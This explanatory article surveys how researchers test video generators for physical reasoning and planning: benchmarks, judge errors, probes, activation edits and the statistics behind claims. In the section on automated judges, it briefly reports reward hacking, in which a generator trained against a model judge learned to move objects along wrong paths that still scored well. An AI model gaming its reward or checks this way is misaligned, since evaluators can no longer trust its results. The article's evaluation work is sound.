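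All of these scores describe models from spring 2026 or earlier, so they do not cover newer generators such as Seedance 2.5 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. OpenAI has also shut down Sora as a commercial video generator, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the generators of autumn 2026. The tests are also changing. *Do Video Generators Track the World Across Segments?* (September 2026) is a benchmark for the harder case in which a model continues a video in several segments and has to keep track of the scene.

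### Transfer to new speeds, tasks and sizes

A model may do well on a benchmark because it has seen similar problems in training. Researchers can test this best when they control the training data. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes of objects moving steadily, colliding or falling. They tested the models on speeds and sizes outside the training range, and on new combinations of familiar objects and events.

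The models were almost perfect within the training range but failed outside it, and making them larger or adding more data did not fix this. They did better on new combinations, and improved further when the training data included more varied combinations. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the closest training example instead of learning a general law. Color had the most influence on which example they imitated, followed by size, speed and shape. Such a model might show a red ball moving at the speed it had in training, even if the opening frames show it moving faster.

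Later experiments with large pretrained generators are more encouraging, although they test new tasks rather than new physical conditions. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* reports the following scores for Wan2.2 after further training on 100 of the suite's tasks. The test used new items from 50 of those tasks and items from 50 tasks withheld from training.

| Training clips | Task types in the training set | Withheld task types |
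|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 200,000 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 500,000 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Humans, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The gain on withheld tasks was about 80% as large as the gain on trained tasks. Both scores stopped rising at about 200,000 clips, with a gap of 15 percentage points between them. A second generator, LTX-2.3, also improved with more data but leveled off at a lower score.

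Some of Wan2.2's improvement on the withheld tasks may come from keeping the scene still and following instructions, rather than from better reasoning. All the tasks reward a model for changing only what the prompt asks it to change. In one withheld task, which required deleting a marked symbol, Sora 2 deleted it but then rearranged the others, while the trained Wan2.2 left them alone. Training also reduced movement in Wan2.2's ordinary videos, from 0.53 to 0.41 on a standard measure. To separate these effects from reasoning, one could train a second copy of Wan2.2 on equally controlled clips that need no reasoning, such as a dot moving along a single corridor, and compare the two copies on the withheld tasks.

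The trained model also sometimes reached the right answer by the wrong method. In a task about filling a gap in a blueprint, it was supposed to try candidate pieces one by one and stop at the piece that fit. Some clips imitated this process, but the trials had no real connection to the choice. Scoring only the final frame would not reveal this problem.

Han and colleagues tested whether training on one maze size transfers to others. They trained two versions of the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit, each on 10,000 mazes of a single size, first with solved examples and then with reinforcement learning. They then tested each version on mazes from 2×2 to 7×7.

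| Size of training mazes | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| No maze training | 0% | 2% |
| 4×4 | 60% | 59% |
| 6×6 | 80% | 81% |
| 8×8 | 72% | 97% |

Han and colleagues conclude that training on harder mazes helps with easier ones. The newer version's results support this, but the older version did worse after training on 8×8 mazes than after training on 6×6 mazes. The results for 4×4 training are also ambiguous. If the test had equal numbers of each size, half of the mazes were no larger than 4×4, so a model could score about 60% by solving nearly all of those and few of the larger ones. Separate success rates for each size would show whether the model had learned a method that extends to larger mazes.

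Models on the same benchmark did best on Sudoku grids of intermediate size, whereas a model that works through the constraints should do best on the smallest grids. Han and colleagues suspect that the standard sizes are more common in the training data, which would explain why the models did worse on unfamiliar small puzzles.

Appearance can matter even more than size. When Liu and colleagues changed the textures in the trap-avoidance game Trapfield, the rate at which Wan-R1 reached the goal fell from 100% to 1.4%. Strict scoring can't explain this drop, because any arrival at the goal counted. In regular mazes, new textures lowered the rate only from 75.0% to 70.8%. Researchers who make claims about transfer therefore need to state what changed between training and test, and in which task.

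### Realistic looks and correct physics

Generated videos can look convincing while showing events that could not happen. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp et al., 2025) measures visual realism and physical accuracy separately. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, contains 396 clips of real experiments, such as objects colliding or liquids flowing, filmed from three angles. A model receives the beginning of an experiment and predicts the next five seconds.

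A program scores the physics by comparing where, when and how much things move in the generated clip and in the real one. The researchers filmed each experiment twice because even real events never repeat exactly, and the similarity between the two recordings sets the maximum score. They measured realism by showing a multimodal language model a real clip and a generated one and asking it which was generated. A video model can do well on this realism test and still get a low physics score.

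The first version of Sora produced the clips that were hardest to tell from real ones, but its physics score was among the lowest. No model reached 30% of the maximum score, and there was no sign that models with more realistic videos did better on physics. Because the method compares each prediction with what actually happened, it can penalize plausible predictions. If a tower of blocks could fall either way, a model that shows it falling to the left will lose points if the real one fell to the right. The scores are therefore most meaningful for experiments with predictable outcomes.

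### The direction of time and the grasp of cause

A model might also recognize that a video is running backward without understanding what caused the events in it. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two abilities, testing 13 open video generators on 1,232 real clips of everyday events, physics experiments, people and animals.

Xie and colleagues added the same noise to a clip and to its reversed version, then measured the model's error in removing it. The test did not require the model to generate any videos. A larger error means the clip is less likely under the model, so the error serves as a surprise score for diffusion models. The first measure, RSI, is the percentage of clips for which the reversed version has the larger error. A model that cannot distinguish forward from reversed clips would score 50%.

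They then used a multimodal language model to sort the clips by whether they show an obvious cause and effect. A hammer shattering a vase does, and a car driving steadily along a highway does not. Both look odd in reverse, but only the vase also has its cause and effect the wrong way round. The second measure is the difference between the two groups:

CCI = RSI(causal clips) − RSI(other clips)

A model that prefers the forward version in 70% of causal clips and 60% of non-causal clips has a CCI of ten percentage points. If it prefers the forward version in 70% of both, its CCI is zero, which suggests that it detects the direction of time but gets no additional help from cause and effect.

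LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo fit the second description, ranking high on RSI but low on CCI. The highest CCI scores came mostly from the Wan and CogVideo families, and Wan2.2-A14B ranked first when Xie and colleagues combined the two measures. Humans did better than the models overall, but not on clips of human actions.

These results show that the two measures can diverge, but a positive CCI is weak evidence that a model understands cause and effect. Shattering glass looks distinctive and almost never appears in reverse, so a model could find the reversed clip unlikely without connecting the hammer to the vase. Xie and colleagues did rule out one simpler explanation by checking that the two groups contain similar amounts of movement. Another weakness of CCI is that a perfect observer would score zero, because it would prefer the forward version of every clip in both groups.

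The ranking did not clearly match human opinion either. When people ranked the models' own videos by how plausible the causes and effects were, the correlation with the benchmark was 0.33, with a p-value of 0.47. A correlation that weak could easily be due to chance, although Xie and colleagues take it as confirmation of the benchmark.

A more direct test would change the cause by giving the generator two nearly identical starting images, one in which the hammer is about to hit the vase and one in which it is about to miss. If the model connects the hammer's impact to the vase breaking, the vase should break only in the first video. This test would also work with commercial generators, whereas RSI and CCI require access to the model's weights.

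### Errors by automated judges

Evaluators often use a multimodal language model as a judge when they cannot write a program to score the clips. In Deng's study, six video generators each attempted 75 small problems, including 3×3 mazes and Sudoku grids with one missing number. GPT-4o's ratings of the 450 clips had a correlation of 0.949 with those of human experts.

The correlation is high partly because the clips differed so much in quality. Five of the six generators failed every chess problem, and one solved about 1% of all the problems. Two judges can easily agree on clips like these. GPT-4o also judged success by comparing the final frame with the solution. In a maze, that frame can show the dot next to the flag, but not whether the dot followed the corridors or passed through a wall.

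Wu and colleagues had a judge compare pairs of clips that people had rated from 1 to 5. The judge picked the same winner as the human raters 89.1% of the time when the ratings differed by more than 1.5 points, but only 47.5% of the time when they differed by half a point or less. It saw only eight frames from each clip, which added to the disagreement. The judge ranked Sora 2 first, while humans preferred the smoother and more physically accurate motion of Seedance 2.0.

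A judge can also rank models well but be unreliable on individual clips. Wu and colleagues' question-based score had a rank correlation of 0.955 with human preferences across 11 model entries, but the best automated judge agreed with people on 74% of individual pairs, excluding ties. Random errors tend to cancel out in a model's average, but they matter a lot when looking for unanticipated abilities, where the evidence may be a handful of successful clips. Reasoning also made up only 40% of the human rating, with consistency and appearance making up the rest, so some of the agreement may reflect how good the clips looked.

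Giving the judge a reference answer helps. In a check by Han and colleagues, showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct answer raised its agreement with human experts from 70.5% to 78.6% for final frames and from 68.0% to 73.3% for the process. These figures combine several criteria, including visual quality, so they do not give the error rate for reasoning alone.

Even so, an error rate of about 21% would be serious when success is rare. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems, and the judge is wrong about 21% of both successes and failures. It will report a success rate of about 27%, and about seven in ten of the clips it passes will be failures. An evaluator can correct the overall rate by scoring a random sample of clips by hand:

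p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here q is the success rate the judge reports, s is the share of real successes it passes, and f is the share of failures it passes. With q = 0.27, s = 0.79 and f = 0.21, the corrected rate p is about 10%. The formula does not identify which clips are real successes, so the evaluator still has to watch any clip they want to present as evidence.

Judges become less reliable when someone trains a model to get high scores from them. Liu and colleagues used the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL to reward a video generator for solving mazes, and the generator learned to move the object along wrong paths. Training favors whatever earns the reward, so it can make a mistake common even if that mistake is rare in ordinary clips. An evaluator who tries many prompts and keeps the one that a judge scores highest faces a milder form of the same risk.

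Rule-based scoring is harder to fool, but a program that checks only the object's path would accept a clip in which a wall disappears before the object gets there. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues penalized changes to the maze. Even with the penalty, the share of the scene that stayed intact in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, fell from 94.1% to 73.0% after reinforcement learning. They say this needs further investigation. Until someone has watched those clips, it is unclear how much of the improvement on Sokoban came from better planning.

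## Looking inside the model for the claimed ability

Some results have two possible explanations, no matter how carefully an evaluator scores the generated videos. In *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on clips of a colored weight moving back and forth on a spring. Every red weight moved slowly and every blue one moved quickly. When they gave the generator opening frames of a red weight moving quickly, it sometimes continued the video with slow motion. The generator may never have learned to continue the motion in the opening frames, or it may have learned this but the color overrode it, and the generated video looks the same in either case.

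Evidence from inside the model can help separate such explanations. A network processes a clip in a series of layers, each of which outputs numbers called activations. Researchers can read these activations, or change them and see how the output changes. Both methods require access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models. Outside researchers cannot use these methods to find out how Veo 3 solved its mazes.

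### Training a probe and checking it

The simplest way to read activations is to train a probe, like the one that told possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips about 58% of the time:

1. Collect clips with known labels, such as the direction in which a ball rolls.
2. Run each clip through the model without changing its weights, and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations. It is usually linear, ŷ = Wh + b, where h stands for the activations and W and b are the fitted numbers.
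4. Test the formula on new clips, then repeat the process for the other layers.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one can work out the answer by itself. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* trained a full V-JEPA predictor on the output of each layer and got good results even from the first layer, where simple probes did poorly. The researchers think the predictor had itself learned what that layer lacked.

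A simple probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons. A probe trained on only 200 clips, with 1,024 numbers per clip, can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Simple probes therefore need several controls.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on three open video generators, using simulated clips of rolling, colliding and flying balls. It then tested the probes on new scenes with a different floor, camera angle, or shape or number of objects. The median R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average, fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan 2.1 and from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5, but from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0. These scores allow for a change of scale, fitted on ten clips from the new scene. Testing only on the original scenes would have made Open-Sora look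 much more like the other two.

When Kneifl and colleagues assigned the labels to the wrong clips, R² dropped to about −0.06, as expected. They also trained probes on the compressed video that the network receives. At a single time step, these probes reached an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12 for the strength of gravity, compared with 0.41 to 0.81 for probes on the activations. The network must therefore have combined information from several moments.

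A probe should do clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, because even random weights mix the inputs in ways that can make information easier to read. The same baseline applies to surprise scores.

In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) measured how irregularly activations changed from frame to frame in four networks trained only on images. Together, the four networks picked out the impossible clip in 93.3% of IntPhys 2 pairs, far more than V-JEPA 2's surprise score did. Internò and colleagues do not argue that these networks represent physics. The result is puzzling because a score based only on unusual movement should get no more than 50% on IntPhys 2's four-part scenes. The clips may contain some other visible cue, and a probe on a video model could be using the same one.

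*Unrelated tasks.* If a probe for counting objects shows the same pattern across the layers as a probe for physics, we can infer little from it about how the model handles physics.

### Where physical information appears in V-JEPA 2

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (February 2026) used unrelated tasks in this way. The researchers trained probes to tell possible from impossible IntPhys clips at every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAEv2. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and then fell, so a probe on the last layer alone would have underestimated how much of this information the model contains.

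They also made 392 simulated clips of a ball moving in eight directions at seven speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the model.

Probes for counting objects, classifying images and recognizing everyday actions showed no such jump, so depth alone does not explain it. But a probe for telling shuffled videos from normal ones showed a similar jump. The researchers call this part of the network the "Physics Emergence Zone", which is a stronger name than the controls justify. A general ability to track how things change over time may appear there, and a model needs that ability to notice both a vanished ball and a shuffled clip.

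The researchers then blocked some of the attention in this part of the network only. Attention is the mechanism that combines information from different places and moments.

| Attention blocked | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Between nearby places | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Between nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
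| Both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking attention between nearby moments reduced the model's accuracy at telling possible clips from impossible ones to about chance, but left the ball's direction mostly readable. Blocking both kinds of attention over shorter distances nearly eliminated the direction information but left accuracy on the clips somewhat above chance. A model can therefore represent a ball's direction without relying on it to recognize an impossible event. The probes' weights also support this, because the weights for the two tasks overlapped no more than random weights would.

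All of these figures come from probes, as does the result of the study's test of whether researchers can control direction. Changing the activations along all the axes the probes use brought the probes' reading to within half a degree of the target. This is weak evidence about the model, because a probe responds to changes along its own axes whether or not the rest of the network does.

### When a video generator settles on a route

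A diffusion model removes noise from a clip in stages, called denoising steps, and most current video generators update all the frames at each step.

In March 2026, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, looked at what the clip would be if the model had to finish it immediately. At any step they could calculate this draft as:

x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v(xₜ, t)

Here xₜ is the partly denoised clip, t is the share of noise, which falls from 1 to 0, and v is the network's estimate of the difference between the noise and the finished clip. The early drafts are blurry, but they show where things move.

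The task was Frozen Lake, a game in which an elf crosses a grid to reach a gift without stepping into a lake. Newman and colleagues counted the changing pixels in each cell and compared the resulting map with the map for the finished clip. For Wan2.2 on 4×4 grids, the two maps were 93% similar after five of 40 steps and nearly identical after ten. On larger grids, the route took longer to settle.

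Two routes across a small grid may overlap substantially anyway, so the 93% needs a comparison. Clips that started from different noise differed by 68% on the same measure. When Newman and colleagues added noise back to a partly finished clip and denoised it again, the new route differed from the old one by at most 25%. The starting noise therefore largely determines the route.

A model that settles on a route early has not necessarily planned it, because a network that picked a route at random in the first step and then drew it would settle just as early. Most of the early routes were wrong. Randomly chosen clips succeeded 41% of the time on 4×4 grids and 1.8% on 10×10 grids.

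Newman and colleagues also wrote a program that scores the early drafts and finishes only the best two. This raised success to 91% on the smallest grids and 9.9% on the largest, which confirms that the drafts predict the final route. But the program uses the lakes' locations, so it solves part of the task itself. It can screen about 70 drafts with the computing power needed for ten full clips, so an evaluator should compare the result with pass@70 rather than pass@2.

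Even with screening, Wan2.2 rarely solved routes of 13 steps or more, while the number of lakes made almost no difference. One reason is that the clip ends before the elf can finish a long route. When Newman and colleagues used a late frame of one clip as the start of the next, success on routes of 10 to 13 steps rose from 16% to 67%. A tracking program also helped here by choosing a frame in which the elf had made legal progress. A failure on a long maze may therefore reflect the length of the clip as well as the model's ability to plan.

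### The case for and against chain-of-frames

Early commitment is hard to reconcile with a literal version of chain-of-frames. If the model worked out a maze route one frame at a time, the end of the route should not be visible in a draft that is still mostly noise. However, the videos that led Wiedemer and colleagues to propose chain-of-frames do look like step-by-step reasoning, and asking for slow movement helps with mazes.

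*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) similarly places most motion planning in the first five of 50 denoising steps. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* proposes that models reason along the denoising steps rather than from frame to frame, which it calls "chain-of-steps". In its main experiment, the researchers used noise to replace either the whole clip at one step or one frame at every step. Replacing the whole clip cut the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame lowered it much less.

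This comparison is weaker than it looks because the network can restore one missing frame from its neighbors, but it can restore a whole clip only from the starting image and the prompt, with fewer steps left. A video of a waving flag, which involves no reasoning, would presumably suffer in the same way. Most of the examples also come from a version of Wan2.2 trained on reasoning tasks, whose drafts showed competing solutions more often than those of ordinary generators. In the study, the answer becomes firm around steps 20 to 30, considerably later than in the Frozen Lake experiment, so the timing seems to depend on the task or the model.

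In *Memento* (November 2026), Tian, Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning Wan2.2 on six kinds of problem, each with four dependent steps. They varied whether the model drew its intermediate results into the picture, such as a running total or a trail behind a ball, and whether it made one long clip or four short ones, with each short clip starting from the last frame of the one before.

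| Problem | One clip | One clip, results drawn | Four clips | Four clips, results drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding five numbers | 7% | 4% | 0% | 93% |
| Maze with four stops in order | 37% | 60% | 46% | 89% |
| Ball bouncing under gravity | 29% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Average of all six | 16% | 18% | 12% | 66% |

Drawing the intermediate results within a single clip barely helped on average. Tian and colleagues argue that this is because the model forms all frames at once, so the running total is not yet fixed when later frames depend on it. Frames became a useful record of earlier steps once the model had to finish one clip before starting the next. Language models have this advantage automatically because they fix each word before producing the next.

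The maze is a partial exception, since drawing a trail in a single clip raised success from 37% to 60%. Frames can therefore support some reasoning even when the model makes them together. The results don't clearly support chain-of-steps either, because using four times as many denoising steps left the average for a single clip at 16%. Tian and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task, so the experiment shows what such networks can learn rather than what they do without that training.

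For generators that denoise all frames together, the evidence is against the literal version of chain-of-frames, in which each frame is a step of reasoning. The literal version may still hold for streaming generators, which *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes as computing a video in sequence. Evaluators need to know which kind of generator they are testing before calling its frames reasoning steps.

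### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can change that information inside the model and check whether the output changes as predicted. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this for image models that count objects. Copying the activations for a second object into a run with one object changed the model's answer from one to two, but only when the activations were copied in the early layers.

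The layers where a probe works best may not be the ones that matter most to the output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* found that probes for impossible events worked best at block 22 of 30 in a small Wan model, but adding noise to the activations had the largest effect around blocks 3 to 5. Noise added early has more layers to spread through, which could explain part of the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the model computes something in the layer where a probe detects it best.

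Kneifl and colleagues used their probes to change videos. They took clips in which a ball would roll to the left and pushed the activations toward "right" early in denoising. As a control, they pushed them toward "left", which never made a ball roll right. In all three models, the push toward "right" reversed more clips than asking in the prompt for a ball that rolls right, which reversed 30% for Wan and 4% or fewer for the other two. This is good evidence that the models use the direction that the probe reads. They could not do the same for other quantities, so nobody has shown in this way that the models use gravity, although it is easy to read from the activations.

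Wang and colleagues applied the method to their red and blue weights. They compared a run in which the generator followed the color with a matching run in which it followed the motion, and used the difference between the activations as an edit. They then learned to predict the edit for new clips from the desired speed and the weight's last visible position and velocity. They scored each edit as:

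R = (ω_edited − ω_color) / (ω_motion − ω_color)

Here ω is how fast the weight oscillates in each video. R is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the motion that fits the opening frames. About 86% of the predicted edits scored between 0.75 and 1.25. The generator could therefore produce the right motion, but the color had overridden it.

Beyond a certain layer, the same edit no longer produced the other motion, even though the signal for that motion was still measurable and a probe could have detected it. A stronger edit to the network's attention did work in later layers, so a failed edit may only mean that the edit was too weak or was made too late in the network.

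The successful edits may instead have switched the generator from one familiar pattern to the other. The training clips contained only slow red weights and fast blue ones, and the edits that made the weight move faster also shifted its future color toward blue. Editing the weight's speed to a value halfway between the two training ranges would help to settle this. If the weight then moves at that speed, the generator is not just switching between two patterns.

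*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) applies a stricter test to world models that run step by step. The researchers change the model's hidden state once, then let it run for twelve steps without further correction. If the edited state represents a coherent new situation, the later predictions should follow from that situation.

For a maze video, an evaluator could train a probe on the model's activations to predict which way the circle will turn at the first junction, then push the activations toward the other turn. The circle should take the other corridor and still stop at the walls. A push of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect. If both pushes send the circle through walls, the edit has only damaged the video.

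### The inductive-bias probe

Ordinary probes look for one quantity at a time. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, addresses the broader question of whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. In their example, a model trained to predict the orbits of planets could do well by learning either Newtonian mechanics or patterns that happen to fit orbits.

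Their method relies on a model's *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of rule it tends to learn from a small amount of data. The researchers specify what should make up the state of the world. They then create many small artificial datasets whose labels depend only on that state, fit the model to each one, and examine how it labels new cases. A model that has learned the state should give the same label to any two inputs that share it. The orbit model predicted orbits well but failed this kind of test, because it did not apply Newtonian mechanics when the researchers adapted it to new tasks.

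The method carries over fairly directly to latent predictors in simulated scenes. In a maze, for example, the state could be the cell the circle occupies. An evaluator could give each cell an arbitrary label, fit a small output layer on a few clips, and test it on clips in which the circle reaches the same cells by other routes. Because the labels are arbitrary and change from one dataset to the next, the model cannot have learned them in training, so any consistent success has to come from how the model already groups the clips.

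This method is harder to use with video generators because they would have to draw the label, and they might fail only at the drawing. Natural video is also difficult because nobody can list everything that belongs to the state of a busy street. A negative result is evidence only against the model representing the state that the evaluator specified. A model might group clips by the remaining distance to the goal instead of by cell, which could be just as useful for solving mazes.

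### Reading behavioral and internal results together

The table assumes that the behavioral test has ruled out the obvious shortcut cues and that a successful probe has passed its controls.

| Behavior | Probe | Edit to the activations | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Finds the information | Changes the output as predicted | The model uses this information for the task, at least in scenes like those tested |
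| Succeeds | Finds the information | Has no effect | The model may solve the task another way, or the edit was too weak or too late |
| Succeeds | Finds nothing | Not possible without a target | The information may be in a form that a simple probe cannot read, or a shortcut cue remains |
| Fails | Finds the information | Restores the right output | The model can do at least part of the task, but something else overrides it |
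| Fails | Finds the information | Has no effect | The information may be a by-product that the model never uses, so there is little reason to credit the ability |
| Fails | Finds nothing | Not possible without a target | The model may lack the ability, but this depends on how thorough both searches were |

When a probe's results disagree with the model's behavior, evaluators can check how the researchers obtained the activations. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* recovered them by running the generator backward from a finished video to noise. Probes were right 82% of the time with 100 backward steps but only 57% with 20, even though the reconstructed videos looked much the same. An evaluator who had used only 20 steps might have concluded that the model contained almost no information about physics.

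## Deciding how strong a claim the evidence supports

"This model can solve mazes" could mean that the model solved a maze in one clip out of twelve, or that it can plan a route through any kind of scene. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by stating which of the following claims the evidence supports.

| Claim | What it requires | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Seen once | A clip that passes the scoring rule and that a person has watched, plus the number of tasks and attempts | A scoring error, or evidence that clips pass just as often by accident |
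| Reliable on fresh items | A success rate on new items that is clearly above guessing, with the prompt and scoring fixed beforehand | Another set of similar items on which the model does no better than guessing |
| Survives changes of appearance | A similar success rate with new colors, textures and orientations | A style in which the model mostly fails |
| Survives removal of the known shortcut cues | More successes than simple programs achieve on items where those cues don't help | An untested cue that explains the remaining successes |
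| Transfers to new kinds of problem | Success on problems that need the same ability but look and work differently | A separate shortcut in each new problem, or evidence that the model had practiced them |

Here, a model is "reliable" if its success rate stays about the same on new items, even if the rate is low. For example, a model that solves about 31% of the mazes in every new set is reliable.

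For most abilities, the Veo 3 sweep supports only the weakest claim, because all twelve clips for a task came from the same image. Wan-R1's results on Trapfield support a stronger claim, but they did not carry over to new textures.

The evidence from a model can also support a claim lower in the table without supporting the ones above it. For example, the model might plan routes well, but only in realistic scenes. Reporting a result for each claim is therefore clearer than giving the model a single grade.

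Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in cognitive tests of AI: the quality of the tasks and prompts, whether the tasks measure the intended ability, and random variation between attempts. Making more clips of the same kind reduces only the uncertainty from random variation. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. They recommend testing a system as a whole because its components are increasingly hard to separate. An evaluator should therefore state whether a claim covers the whole product or only its video network.

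### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a video generator on mazes, with one clip per maze. The results in this example are invented. The "random walker" is a program that makes only legal moves and turns at random.

| Test | Solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 4 of 12 | 33% | 14% to 61% |
| Fresh mazes | 62 of 200 | 31% | 25% to 38% |
| Recolored and mirrored mazes | 58 of 200 | 29% | 23% to 36% |
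| Mazes where heading toward the goal leads to a dead end | 22 of 200 | 11% | 7% to 16% |
| Random walker on the dead-end mazes | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3% to 10% |

Suppose also that all the mazes have similar route lengths and numbers of junctions, and that the random walker solves about 6% of the ordinary ones too. The generator's 31% on fresh mazes is then far above chance, so its success is not due to luck. Changing the appearance lowered the rate by two percentage points, with a 95% interval from a seven-point gain to an eleven-point loss. The ability therefore persists under these changes, though it may be moderately weaker.

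The generator's success rate fell from 31% on ordinary mazes to 11% on the dead-end mazes, where heading toward the goal stopped working. Its lead over the random walker fell from 25 points to five, so most of its success on ordinary mazes probably came from heading toward the goal.

The remaining five points could be due to chance. If the generator's and the walker's results are independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap is:

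(0.11 − 0.06) ± 1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.054

The interval for the other five points runs from about −0.4 to 10.4 percentage points, so the generator may have no ability beyond following the cue, or it may solve another 10% of these mazes in some other way. A preference for simple explanations, such as Morgan's canon, is not evidence that the cue accounts for those five points too. The report should therefore conclude that a goal-direction cue explains most of the generator's success and that the rest is undecided.

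The easiest next step is to run the random walker, a simple program, a hundred thousand times. This requires no new clips and will give the evaluator its success rate almost exactly. If the rate is still 6%, it will lie below the generator's interval of 7% to 16%, and chance will be an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the rate is 8%, the question will remain open.

The evaluator should then confirm the result on new mazes. If the walker's rate is already known, about 210 new mazes would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five percentage points. If the walker's rate has to be estimated from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 485 mazes.

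Even a clear gap would not prove that the generator plans its route, because it might be using another cue. The dead-end mazes could also hide an ability to plan, since simply heading toward the goal fails in them. A generator that simply heads toward the goal on 70% of attempts and plans on the other 30% could score at most 30%, even if it plans perfectly.

A better test would use mazes in which the turn toward the goal is correct at half of the junctions. A program that follows the cue should then do about as well as the random walker, so any success beyond that must come from something else. A signature test that checks whether most failed clips end in dead ends that point toward the goal would also help.

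This evaluation provides no evidence about transfer to new kinds of problem. A sliding-block puzzle might test that, since the generator would also have to plan several moves but would have no corridor to follow.

### Which clips count as separate evidence

The intervals in the example assume 200 unrelated mazes. If the evaluator had made ten clips of each of 20 mazes, the results would be much less certain, because clips of the same maze tend to succeed or fail together. A common approximation for the effective number of independent clips is:

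n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between clips of the same maze is 0.5, 200 clips grouped ten to a maze provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. The 95% interval around a success rate of 31% would then run from roughly 16% to 46%. Mirrored and recolored versions of one maze also form a group.

Hristov and colleagues handled this problem in their platform experiment by treating each configuration of the scene as one unit. Their 3,072 clips covered only 256 configurations, with twelve versions of each. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew configurations at random, with replacement, and kept all the versions of each one together. An evaluator can do the same with mazes by drawing whole mazes instead of clips, recalculating the success rate a few thousand times, and taking the middle 95% of the results.

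Treating related observations as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021) warn in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* that it makes intervals too narrow, so other researchers struggle to repeat the result.

### Testing many tasks and fixing the rules in advance

Testing many tasks produces false positives even when each test is sound. If a model had none of 62 abilities and an evaluator tested for each separately at the usual 5% significance level, about three would seem to be present. The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Hristov and colleagues used it for four comparisons in the platform experiment, so they reported 98.75% intervals instead of 95% intervals. If the five-point gap in the maze example were one of four planned comparisons,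 its interval would widen to about −1.9 to 11.9 points.

The correction makes real abilities harder to detect, so it suits the retest on fresh items better than the first sweep.

Scoring thresholds also need to be set on data separate from the test data. In a maze test, the evaluator can use a few dozen hand-scored clips from the tuning set to decide how far the circle may overlap a wall before a clip fails. Hristov and colleagues set their surprise threshold on one set of clips and found that it failed on new ones. They could not have found this if they had used the same clips for both steps.

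*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. For the dead-end mazes, the evaluator would name the suspected cue, the comparison program, the number of mazes and the smallest gap that would matter. Without this record, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator predicted the goal-direction effect or tried twenty cues and reported the one that showed an effect.

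The plan should also include a rule for when to stop collecting data. *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a survey of researchers, lists collecting more data until the result is significant among its examples of questionable practices. An evaluator who checks the gap after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as it is significant, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

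Researchers can change a preregistered plan if they disclose the changes. For *Trialling Meta-Research in Comparative Cognition* (2020), Farrar, Altschul and colleagues posted their methods in advance and planned to examine 200 animal experiments. A search error had led them to expect far more papers than they found, so they examined 116 and explained why. Hristov and colleagues likewise labeled the analyses they had added or corrected after seeing data.

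### Small samples and replication in animal research

Researchers who study animal minds often have very few subjects. Farrar, Altschul and colleagues examined 116 experiments on how animals understand physical objects and found a median sample of seven animals. Depending on the definition, 44% to 59% of the papers made positive claims about the animals' abilities and only 10% to 17% made negative ones. Reported p-values became less common just above 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance, which suggests that some nonsignificant results were never published.

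In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues estimated the *power* (the chance of detecting a real effect) of studies of animal learning, memory and decision-making. The average was 17%, or 9% after correcting for publication bias. With power that low, a study usually reaches significance only when chance makes the measured effect larger than the real one. Mizuno and colleagues estimate that, after the correction, significant results overstated the true effect nearly eightfold on average.

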